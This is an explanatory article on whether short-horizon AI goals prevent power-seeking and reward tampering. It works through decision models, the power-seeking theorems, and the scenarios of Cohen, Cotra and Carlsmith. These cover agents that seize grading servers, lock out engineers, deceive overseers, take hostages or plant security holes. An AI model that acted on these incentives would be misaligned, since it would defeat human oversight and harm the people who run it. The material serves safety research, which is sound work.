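# Short-Horizon AI Goals That Still Favor Seizing Control or Tampering with Reward

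## What a short horizon is and why it is expected to reduce conflict

An AI agent's horizon is the length of time, or the number of steps, over which it cares about outcomes. Suppose two agents are equally skilled, but one wants the best score it can get on its current task by 5 pm today, while the other wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, ever. Control of a large company or a government would help the paperclip agent even if gaining it took twenty years, because the agent could use it at any time afterward. Control would help the first agent only if it could gain it and use it to raise its score before 5 pm. Several researchers find this difference reassuring, because if developers can build useful systems that care only about the near future, those systems should have much less reason to fight people for power.

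"Wants" and "cares" can have a modest meaning here. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, gives one in which an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to reach that goal.

### Rewards, episodes and control

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers give an agent numerical rewards and adjust it toward the behavior that earns more of them. The quantity the agent maximizes, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, is

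G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later keeps about 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps later keeps about 0.004%. The weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), which is 100, so about 100 steps matter to such an agent. This figure, 1/(1 − γ), is its effective horizon. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, uses the same expression, and adds that an agent with a poor model of the world often plans better with a smaller γ than the one by which its designers judge it.

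An agent that discounts future rewards still gives some weight to those beyond its effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that holds all but 1% of the weight, which gives a horizon of 459 steps for the same γ. An agent with a finite horizon, by contrast, gives no weight to anything that happens after a certain step, as with the 5 pm deadline. How long either kind of horizon lasts in clock time depends on the length of a step. A hundred steps last less than two minutes if each step is a second, but more than three months if each is a day.

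An episode is the set of actions that share one reward in training. Designers often use the word for a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns against reading too much into that label in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, this episode can last at most six months, because no adjustment to the model could have depended on anything later. It may well be shorter. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes too late to affect the current episode's reward.

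The reward channel is the chain of people, code and hardware that turns a judgment of the agent's work into its recorded reward. Suppose a developer wants a working program and scores the agent by running tests. An agent that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into flawed reward signals, where the agent does exactly what the scoring rules favor, and badly fenced environments, where it exploits a bug or an omission, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Reward tampering goes further, because the agent alters the reward channel itself, for example by opening the file where the test program records its results and writing in a perfect score. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents, also distinguishes reward tampering from reward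 hacking.

Seizure means taking control of a resource or process against the will of those who hold it. It can be as small as locking engineers out of a grading server. Takeover is seizure on a scale that leaves humanity unable to regain control. The arguments that a short horizon reduces conflict mostly concern takeover, so they do not necessarily apply to smaller seizures.

### Three horizons under one name

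Writers use "horizon" to mean how far into the future a model's training signal extends, how far its learned goal extends, or how long a task it can complete. These three lengths can differ for the same model.

Carlsmith gives the example of a model that developers reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, so the training signal covers only those ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within that window, or it might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, which could produce much the same behavior and reward during training. Training in this case neither requires the longer goal nor penalizes it for extending past ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which has run for a few billion years and so cannot have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about those effects.

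The length of task a system can complete depends on its ability, while the case for short horizons depends on how far ahead its learned goal reaches. A system that can carry out a week-long software project may care only about the grade at the end, and a system with a goal that has no time limit may be too unreliable to finish an hour's work. The two are linked in practice, because developers who want a model to do long tasks may well train it on long episodes, which is one way horizons lengthen. But ten-minute training episodes, or failure at any task that takes a day, do not establish how far ahead a model's goal reaches.

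### Why power is useful, and why a deadline makes it less so

Short horizons are supposed to relieve the worry about instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals share some intermediate aims, because money, computing power, freedom from interference and continued operation help with almost anything. Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis adds that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and from the much stronger claim that it will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He argues that the leading defenses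 of the thesis fail to establish the strongest claim.

A short horizon blocks an earlier step in the argument for power-seeking than the scruples Thorstad discusses. An agent without scruples still gains nothing from power that arrives after the last moment it cares about, so for that agent even the modest claim that power would help is false.

Seeking power usually means giving up reward now for more later, so an agent that heavily discounts future reward has less reason to do it. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and a bid for power would forfeit the first ten steps' reward and then double its reward from step 1,000 onward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent would lose about 9.6 in discounted reward and gain about 0.004. If only γ changes, to 0.9999 (an effective horizon of 10,000 steps), it would lose about 10 and gain about 9,000. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic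 Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) likewise derives a break-even condition in which confronting humans benefits the agent only above a critical discount factor.

None of this applies to power that benefits an agent quickly. General theory is also less helpful for predicting small seizures of power than large ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes instrumental convergence and finds that in many situations an agent's options have no clear ranking by power, so the thesis predicts little. It predicts more where absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. For an agent that has an hour left and a chance to take over the grading server, one has to ask what controlling that server would achieve within the hour.

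### The argument from temporal scope

Carlsmith gives the fullest version of the argument, as part of a comparison between two kinds of misaligned model. A schemer performs well in training to gain power later, typically in service of a very long-term goal. An on-episode reward seeker cares only about getting high reward on its current episode. Carlsmith thinks schemers are much scarier, partly because their goals extend further into the future.

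Suppose, he says, that neither an AI takeover nor a seizure of the reward process will be feasible for at least six months. A reward seeker whose episode is shorter than that would benefit from preparing or supporting a takeover only after the episode had ended, when it no longer cares what happens. So it has no incentive to start a takeover, help other AI systems with theirs, or work toward seizing the reward process. If it had evidence that other AIs were planning a takeover, and giving that evidence to humans would raise its reward on the episode, it would have an incentive to do so. A schemer in the same position, by contrast, has reason to start work at once, for instance by planting a security hole in the developer's code to help it escape later, or by producing safety research designed to fail.

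He connects this to a looser idea of ambition. A model told to make between three and five paperclips before 5 pm can achieve more than 99% of its goal without doing anything destructive, unlike a model told to maximize paperclips across all time and space. But he cautions that a modest goal can still drive an agent to extremes if it optimizes hard enough. For example, a system trying to be certain of its answer to one math problem might take over a great deal of computing power to check it repeatedly. The deadline limits how long the agent can keep doing this, but does not make it stop at 99%.

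Carlsmith also acknowledges other limits on the argument. He is concerned mainly with models of roughly human ability, for which a six-month wait is easy to suppose. He says outright that a reward seeker would try to seize control of the reward process if it had the opportunity. The argument also becomes less reassuring as episodes get longer, and a goal that sounds brief may have no end. For example, a model that cares that a certain number in a database is never edited has a reason to hold power indefinitely to protect it. A model that cares only about its current episode may also hide its intentions if it expects that humans who discovered them would shut it down partway through.

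### Short horizons by design

Carlsmith asks what a model with a short horizon would do if training happened to produce one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) specifies an agent designed to have one. At each step, this short time horizon agent uses what it has learned to project the future, but only N steps ahead. It finds the best plan within this truncated world and takes the plan's first action in the real world. It can repeat this process indefinitely.

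Holtman claims three advantages for a planning horizon of N steps. The agent never starts a plan to build capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps, so overseers can more easily interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. Designers can make some mistakes in the reward function, because misvaluing events that can happen only in the far future has no immediate effect on safety. And if humans ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short horizon.

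That last advantage helps in winning a conflict that has already started. The claim about long-term plans concerns whether a conflict starts, but it rules out only preparation. Holtman's agent also differs from the agent with the 5 pm deadline, which at 4:59 has a minute left to gain anything. His agent's window moves with it, so N steps always remain. If ordinary work puts the agent in a position where seizing control would benefit it within N steps, it will seize control, even though it never planned to reach that position.

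Barak and Edelman apply the idea to the whole economy. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a powerful AI system with long-term goals could exist. But they think humans would lose control only if such systems were the only powerful ones in several key domains, and they doubt this will happen. A long-term AI would face people using excellent short-term AI systems as engineers, advisers, security tools and monitors. It would need a decisive advantage over that combination, and they expect intelligence to give less of an advantage over longer horizons, because the world, like the weather, becomes unpredictable beyond some range, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. As evidence, they cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of large firms average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. This is weak evidence about machines, whose abilities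 need not fall within the human range.

Barak and Edelman expect powerful systems to be trained on short-term objectives, because long ones provide too little useful signal. When a reward comes only after a long series of actions, and any action can lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful signal falls exponentially with the length of the series. If each action carries a 1% risk, about 37% of 100-action attempts reach the end, compared with about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 actions. They say that machines trained on short-term objectives "cannot by design have any long-term goals." Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned by predicting the next word or word fragment. If it had been maximizing its score over a whole passage of its own writing, it could have made a few bad predictions to fill the page with the word "blah," then predicted each further "blah"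 almost perfectly, but it did not. The example shows a short objective producing short-sighted behavior in one fairly simple system. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman allow that a series of short training episodes might, for subtle reasons, produce long-term goals, but they think that problem is easier than aligning a system whose makers intend it to care about the distant future.

When they wrote, reinforcement learning had, in their words, "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it widely to train language-model agents on many-step tasks, so their forecast about training is dated. They also define a long-term goal as one with a horizon similar to that of taking over the world, which they picture as founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. The problem with this definition is that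 it assumes takeover is slow, and so rules out a short-term system aiming at it.

### How long control takes to win and use

Carlsmith's six months and Holtman's N steps rest on the same assumption. Carlsmith makes it an explicit condition in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* An AI system will seek power in the worrying way only if it cares about consequences far enough ahead for the attempt to succeed and for the resulting power to help with its goal. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it might not have time. His earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* gives the example of an AI that wants coffee within five minutes. If taking over the world takes longer than that, it doesn't help the AI get the coffee in time.

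He adds that how much time is enough depends on how fast the system can gain power and use it. He expects the most dangerous kinds of power-seeking, which aim at large amounts of resources, to require a fair amount of patience. He also thinks many of the tasks people want from AI are too short for power-seeking on that scale to help, though "help this company grow over the next five years" is an exception.

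The seizure time, τ, runs from the start of an attempt to seize control until the agent has secure control. For a given agent and prize, a short horizon H is reassuring only if τ plus the time needed to turn control into something the agent values exceeds H.

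## When seizing control pays off before the horizon ends

Even if an agent could gain control and use it before its horizon ends, trying may not be worthwhile, because the agent gives up ordinary reward during the attempt and may fail. A small decision model, created for this reference as an illustration, compares the lost reward and the risk of failure with the benefit of control.

### Reward at every step

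Suppose an agent earns r per step for honest work. It can instead try to seize control, which takes τ steps, and it earns nothing during them. The attempt succeeds with probability p, after which the agent earns R per step until its horizon ends. If the attempt fails, the agent earns nothing more. Over H steps, honest work brings in rH and the attempt brings in pR(H − τ) on average, so the attempt is better when

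H > τ · pR/(pR − r), provided that pR > r.

If r = 0.5, R = 1, p = 0.9 and τ = 10, the threshold is 10 × 0.9/0.4 = 22.5 steps. With 20 steps left, honest work earns 10 and the attempt earns 9. With 30 steps left, honest work earns 15 and the attempt earns 18.

If honest work yields r = 0.85 per step, the threshold rises to 180 steps. At 0.95, no horizon is long enough, because even instant control would yield only 0.9 per step on average. Satiation, giving an agent nearly all it wants while it appears to cooperate, works by raising r in this way. The threshold is proportional to τ, so if the system could seize control ten times faster, the original threshold would fall to 2.25 steps.

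H here is the number of steps remaining. An agent with a fixed deadline 100 steps away has reason at the start to try to seize control, but no reason once fewer than 22.5 steps remain. Waiting shortens the time it would have control, so if it is going to try, it should try at once. Holtman's agent always has N steps left, so if N is above the threshold, the incentive never goes away.

The threshold of 22.5 steps assumes that the agent has to stop working during the attempt. If it can run the attempt in the background and collect its ordinary reward until the attempt succeeds or fails, the threshold falls to τ, or 10 steps. If a failed attempt also goes unnoticed, so that the agent can return to work as before, trying yields more expected reward than not trying whenever H exceeds τ and R exceeds r, even when honest work yields a reward of 0.95.

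*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a similar break-even point for recommender systems and chatbots that can change what their users want. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system kept showing them to him. The system loses 100 points for the first such recommendation and gains 100 for each later one, so it breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third step onward by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The paper also proves, for a fairly broad class of simple cases, that if influencing the user gives a higher average reward in the long run, an agent with a long enough horizon will do it. That condition plays the same role as pR > r.

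They do not conclude that short horizons are safe. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but erodes trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. Seizing control can also bring more reward in the short run and less in the long run. Suppose that in the first example people take control back after 100 steps and shut the agent down. The attempt then yields at most 90 on average, which honest work exceeds after 180 steps. Only agents with horizons between 22.5 and 180 steps would try it, and lengthening the horizon beyond 180 steps would make the agent safer.

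### Discounting and hasty attempts

An agent that discounts future reward has no last step, so the comparison runs over an endless future. Honest work is worth r/(1 − γ), and the attempt is worth pRγ^τ/(1 − γ), because the reward from control starts τ steps late. The attempt is better when

γ^τ > r/(pR).

With the original numbers, an attempt to seize control pays off only if γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.556, which requires a γ above about 0.943. That corresponds to an effective horizon of about 17.5 steps, less than the 22.5 that an agent with a hard deadline would need, because reward after step 17.5 still counts. An effective horizon is therefore a poor substitute for a hard deadline when a developer wants to rule out an attempt.

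A low discount factor also favors haste. Suppose the agent has a second way to seize control that takes two steps instead of ten but works only 60% of the time. With γ at 0.96, the ten-step attempt is best. At 0.93, it is worse than honest work, but the two-step attempt is better than both. Honest work is best only when γ falls below about 0.913. So a developer who lowers γ from 0.96 to 0.93 gets a more reckless attempt. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with the same tradeoff in a harmless setting, where developers want language models to reach correct answers in fewer words. At smaller discount factors, the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) can sacrifice some chance of success for speed.

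The model has a single threshold in γ because it is simple. In the variant where people take control back after 100 steps, attempting to seize control is optimal only when γ is between about 0.943 and 0.991. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves more generally that even when an agent has only two policies to choose from, the better one can switch any number of times as γ changes. Lowering γ can therefore move an agent into a range where seizing control is optimal, as well as out of one.

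### One reward at the end of the episode

In the calculations so far, a shorter horizon reduces the payoff from seizing control because the agent has fewer steps in which to collect R. But according to *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research about models that pursue whatever training selects for, it is standard practice to give a language model a single reward at the end of the episode. An agent that wants that reward needs to control the reward channel only when the grade is entered.

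The break-even condition then has no H in it. If honest work earns an expected grade of g, and a successful attempt earns full marks of 1 and a failed one 0, the attempt is better when

p > g, provided that the agent can finish before grading.

Let g be 0.6 and p be 0.7. The attempt is worth 0.7, compared with 0.6 for not making it, whether grading is 20 steps away or 1,000. If the attempt takes ten steps, cutting the episode from 1,000 steps to 20 doesn't discourage it, but cutting the episode below ten makes it impossible. The discount factor γ doesn't change the comparison either, because both grades arrive at the same time and are reduced equally.

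A tighter deadline can make seizing control more attractive. An agent with only 20 steps to write a difficult program may expect a grade of 0.2 for honest work, compared with 0.6 if it had more time. If seizing control takes few steps, the deadline hardly changes the odds of success, and an attempt with a 30% chance of success becomes worthwhile.

Developers can respond by penalizing failed attempts. If a failed attempt gets a grade of −1, an attempt at p = 0.7 has an expected grade of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 the agent expects from doing the work. In general, if g is the expected grade from doing the work, a penalty of size c raises the probability of success needed to justify an attempt to (g + c)/(1 + c), here 80%. But this calculation assumes that the agent chooses once, at the start. Suppose instead that the expected grade of 0.6 reflects a 60% chance of full marks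 and a 40% chance of nothing, and that the agent can tell before grading that its work has failed, with enough time left to seize control.

| Plan | Expected grade, no penalty | Expected grade, penalty of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Seize control at the start | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Work honestly, and seize control only if the work fails | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The third plan is best in both columns. Once the honest attempt has failed, the agent compares 0.4 with zero, so the penalty that kept it honest at the start no longer does. A penalty of just over 0.33 is enough to deter an attempt to seize control at the start, but deterring the fallback takes a penalty of more than 2.33, seven times as large. An agent facing a certain zero will accept any chance of success if there is no penalty, and any chance better than even if the penalty is −1.

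An agent with long-term goals might turn down such odds and wait for a better opportunity, but an on-episode reward seeker can't wait because, as Redwood Research notes, the current episode is its only chance. The risk to oversight is therefore greatest late in a task that is going badly, provided a quick attempt is still possible.

### The power-seeking theorems and the discount factor

The model determines when seizing control would serve a given goal. A group of theorems concerns how many goals would favor power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats the world as a finite set of states, each with its own reward. It measures a state's power by how much reward an ideal agent could collect from there onward, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for discounting. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown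 state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

They then imagine reassigning the same rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if it is true in at least as many of these rearrangements as the opposite claim. In this sense, they prove that most reward functions favor an action that keeps more options open, for every γ from 0 to 1. The result requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including when the agent reaches each state, and they acknowledge that this symmetry is hard to satisfy.

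Turner and colleagues' more widely applicable theorem covers only γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Temporary losses don't affect that average, so the agent would not care how long seizing control took or how much reward it lost along the way. For any particular final state, most reward functions lead the agent to avoid ending up there. Shutdown is one such state, so the agent tends to avoid it. For γ just below 1, Turner and colleagues prove that an action which gains strictly more power at γ = 1 still gains more, but they leave open whether it is also the best action. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

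At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, an agent choosing between two rooms is as likely to do best by entering the one with fewer options as the one with more. A state's power can also depend on γ. One state in their example lets the agent stay put or visit a neighboring state where it cannot remain. Its power is 2/3 when γ is close to 0, the same as if the agent could stay in either place, and falls to 7/12 at γ = 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which uses the same measure, suggests that greedier agents might tend to accumulate short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. So the more general argument for expecting agents to seek power is missing for short-horizon agents, but the theorems do not establish that these agents avoid it.

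Thorstad objects to counting states to predict behavior, and imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favor entering it. If that result is a good guide to behavior, developers can easily prevent resistance to shutdown by adding Dreamland. But counting states is a poor way to predict resistance if a sensible agent would recognize that entering Dreamland amounts to being shut down. This criticism of applying the theorem to real agents seems right, though it does not affect the break-even calculations, which start from an agent whose reward is already known.

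Later theorems drop some of the original assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results from ideal agents to any decision process that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar apply this to a trained agent that must choose, in an unfamiliar situation, between shutting down and continuing to run.

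The argument starts with a goal that fits everything the agent did in training but makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Suppose the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The altered goal fits the training record equally well, because training never involved either state. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly, so the altered goal makes it avoid shutdown if the discounted number of visits exceeds one. With n such states available, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training record lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least half for one state and 90% for nine.

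The discount factor determines how many states qualify. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, γ must be above about 0.82 for a state ten steps away to qualify, and above about 0.97 for one 100 steps away. A lower γ therefore reduces n, and if no state qualifies, the theorem gives no result. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent has learned a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The random choice is the hardest assumption to accept, since training might well favor some fitting goals over others.

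These theorems assume that no one resists the agent. It loses no reward while trying to avoid shutdown and risks no punishment if it fails, so we cannot use them to determine whether a particular seizure is worth attempting.

### Uncertainty and restraint

The model above fixes the seizure time τ, but a real agent would have to guess it, and this uncertainty can favor an attempt. With γ = 0.93 and the original payoffs, a seizure that takes ten steps is not worthwhile. If it is equally likely to take two steps or 18, the average is still ten, but the attempt is slightly better than honest work because, under discounting, finishing eight steps early gains more than finishing eight steps late loses. With a single reward at the end, the effect depends on the deadline. The same uncertainty lowers the chance of finishing in time from certainty to one half if grading is 12 steps away, and raises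 it from zero to one half if grading is eight steps away.

The agent also acts on its own estimate of p. In the first example, an agent that believes its odds are 90% when they are really 50% will try to seize control whenever it has more than 22.5 steps left, though no horizon would justify trying at its true odds. A horizon chosen to make seizure irrational does not protect people from an agent that overestimates its chances.

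Finally, the model assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the same assumption in a 2024 theorem on shutdown, in which the agent cares about the results of tampering with its off switch but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. An agent's other goals, such as respecting human preferences, may outweigh its interest in staying on. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but it drops it when he asks.

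If an agent dislikes seizing control as much as losing 10 units of reward, the threshold in the first example rises from 22.5 steps to 47.5, and a large enough reward will still outweigh the dislike. If the agent refuses outright, it won't seize control however long its horizon is. A pure on-episode reward seeker has neither kind of restraint. Redwood Research expects real models to have more mixed motives, which could include some decency as well as some interest in long-term power.

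## Tampering with a reward channel and then defending it

The break-even calculations treated an attempt to seize control as a single event with a duration and a chance of success. An attempt to seize a reward channel has several stages, and the agent can get through most of them before it has to fight people to stop them from correcting the reward.

### From the task to the channel

The computer scientist Michael Cohen explains the early stages with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always correct about how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box's owners want an AI agent to improve the world, so they point a camera at the box. A program reads the digits in the picture and passes them to the agent as its reward.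 Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

Two explanations of its reward fit everything the agent has seen so far. The reward may equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model because the box is farther from the agent, or the number the camera records, which he calls the proximal model. The two make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model.

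The failure in Cohen's box example arises because the number on the box has to reach the agent through physical equipment. People often blame this kind of failure on a badly chosen goal, but that can't be the cause here because the number is exactly what the box's owners care about.

The agent next has to find that acting on the channel takes less effort than doing the task. Improving the world might take decades of work on disease and poverty, while writing a "1" on a piece of paper takes a second. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent might also influence the reward function itself, which developers often train from human feedback. The agent could design an update that replaces this function with one that always gives the maximum reward. People can easily see how such tricks would raise the reward, so the paper finds no reason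 in principle why an advanced system trained to maximize reward could not use them.

Finally, the agent has to keep its owners from correcting the altered reward before it counts. They will take the paper away when they notice it, and they may switch the agent off. Until then, the agent has cheated them of its work but has not had to oppose them directly. If it needs the paper to stay up, it has to deceive them, lock them out of the room or overpower them.

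### How long the altered reward has to last

Suppose a test program writes a score to a file at 5:00, a training program reads the file at 5:01, and the agent cares only about the score that the training program reads. If the agent overwrites the file a second before 5:01, it doesn't need to defend the change, because no one can react in time. If it has to act earlier, it may need to hide the change until 5:01. But if reward arrives at every step until the agent's horizon ends, the agent has to keep control of the channel that whole time.

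In an early model of tampering, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that an agent can use to change its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports their argument that a reinforcement learning agent will choose the box because it gives a constant reward of 1, while the average reward without it is lower. The paper cautions that their arguments are not complete proofs. The model leaves out people who might correct the agent by taking the box away, so an agent using the box has no reason to interfere with anyone.

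*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacking, describes a simulated agent that pushes boxes into a hole on a grid, usually four squares by four. The agent earns 1 for each box, although the designers want it to push in only one. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With two boxes, the agent earns 1 if it pushes one straight in, but it can earn 2 if it first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes in both. The camera is an overseer rather than part of the reward channel, but the incentive is similar, because disabling it first lets the agent collect more reward afterward. This incentive can arise when the agent optimizes reward over the next dozen moves, but not when it optimizes only the reward from its next move.

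We can extend the earlier decision model to compare tampering with and without defense. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a tampered channel gives 1. Tampering is instant, but after each step there is a 5% chance that people notice and shut the agent down. Alternatively, the agent can spend ten steps locking people out, with no reward, and then receive 1 per step with no risk of shutdown.

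| Steps left | Honest work | Tampering without defense | Locking people out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 12.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 19.9 | 90 |

The agent does best by tampering and leaving the channel undefended if fewer than 25 steps remain, and by locking people out if 25 or more remain. So in this example, a shorter horizon stops the agent from locking people out but not from tampering.

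If the agent cannot lock people out, a short horizon makes tampering more likely. The agent with 100 steps left does honest work because it would probably lose most of its future reward if it tampered, while the agent with five steps left tampers because it has little future reward to lose.

### What the agent would have to seize

An agent trying to maximize "reward" would have to control different things depending on what the word refers to. Cotra works through three readings in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on human feedback and then deploys a huge number of copies to do scientific research. The copies work so fast that people lose track of what they are doing, and Magma takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

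Alex might care about the number that Magma ultimately records for the episode. It would then have to seize the data center that holds the record, edit the number, and defend the building against people trying to retake it and replace the number with a very negative one.

Or Alex might care about certain people entering a high number. In that case it would have to take those people hostage, force them to enter the number, and fight off anyone who came to rescue them.

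If Alex cares about people believing, over the long run, that it is doing a good job, it would have to control everything they see of its work. It could show them impressive logs and bug reports that have nothing to do with what is happening in the data center. It could also change their beliefs directly, through drugs or brain surgery, or kill the people who are harder to fool.

Cotra argues that once Alex is powerful enough, seizing control will serve it better than continued cooperation under most interpretations of reward. But these interpretations differ greatly in what an agent with little time would have to do. Editing a number can take seconds if the agent already has access to the file. Taking hostages means reaching people and overcoming whoever protects them. Fooling someone for a minute may be easy, but keeping them fooled takes continued effort, and an agent whose goal ends at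 5 pm has no reason to continue the deception after that.

The word "ultimately" also matters because an agent that cares about the final contents of Monday's record has reason to guard that record on Tuesday and every day after. Its goal concerns only one episode but has an unlimited time horizon, as in Carlsmith's example of a model that never wants a certain database entry edited. An on-episode reward seeker, by contrast, doesn't care if someone corrects its reward a year later.

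This complicates the obvious remedy of correcting rewards after the fact. Cotra expects Magma to look back through Alex's past actions and replace good rewards with very negative ones where it finds misconduct. If an agent cares about the corrected reward, such corrections make overwriting its reward less valuable unless it defends the change, but they also give it a reason to prevent the correction. Cotra points out that if Alex can stop the engineers from changing its rewards before they understand its plan, they can't penalize the plan at all. If the corrections regularly feed back into training, they also lengthen the episode as Carlsmith defines it, because training then penalizes the model for later consequences.

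### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Cohen's magic box comes from a paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). It identifies six assumptions under which a sufficiently advanced agent, planning over the long term in an environment it has to learn about, would seize control of its reward with disastrous results for people. Cohen explains them on the podcast and in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

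1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. Cohen imagines an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to guess what earns reward in each game and test the guess early.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. If two explanations are about equally plausible and it has plenty of time left, it will run a cheap test. If one is a billion times more likely and only the next five rewards matter, it won't.
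3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model. Cohen thinks a chess program would have one, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than an explanation involving Earth, a computer and a memory cell. But an agent that has to understand computers and cameras to do its job can represent the second kind of explanation at little extra cost.
4. Testing the two models against each other is cheap, as it is with the piece of paper.
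5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. Here the achievement is lasting control of the reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game that can be won. People who want to keep control are that opponent.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent comes to believe that reward depends on what the camera sees, and under the last two, it can act on that belief despite human resistance. It would keep adding defenses even if they only raised its chance of getting maximum reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, because it places no value on the energy it would save by stopping. Cohen says that a comet might still hit even if no people were left to resist the agent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes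 the result as competition for energy that leaves people none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter, in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't just change a line of its own code, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would shut it down the next day, so the change would be worthwhile only if the agent also stopped them. In the table, the agent with 100 steps left faces this choice, and undefended tampering is its worst option.

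Cohen also doubts that people could use other AI systems to guard the channel. If the guards want reward too, the agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, forever. The offer depends on the guards having long horizons. A guard that cares only about the next hour would not value reward next year, although it might still accept a bribe delivered within the hour.

### Where a short horizon breaks the argument

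The argument requires long-term planning, though it does not specify how many steps ahead an agent must plan. Cohen says that a sufficiently myopic agent, such as one that cares only about its next five rewards, should not behave this way, because the assumption that a test sacrifices little reward no longer holds. If holding up the paper takes one step, the test uses a fifth of a five-step agent's horizon but hardly any of a million-step agent's.

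This objection to the argument is fairly weak, because the agent may not need to run the test. Cohen explains that an agent can learn from all its past episodes while caring only about reward in the current one. A language model may also have read about how developers train and grade such models, so it could begin a ten-minute task already knowing that a file of test results determines its score.

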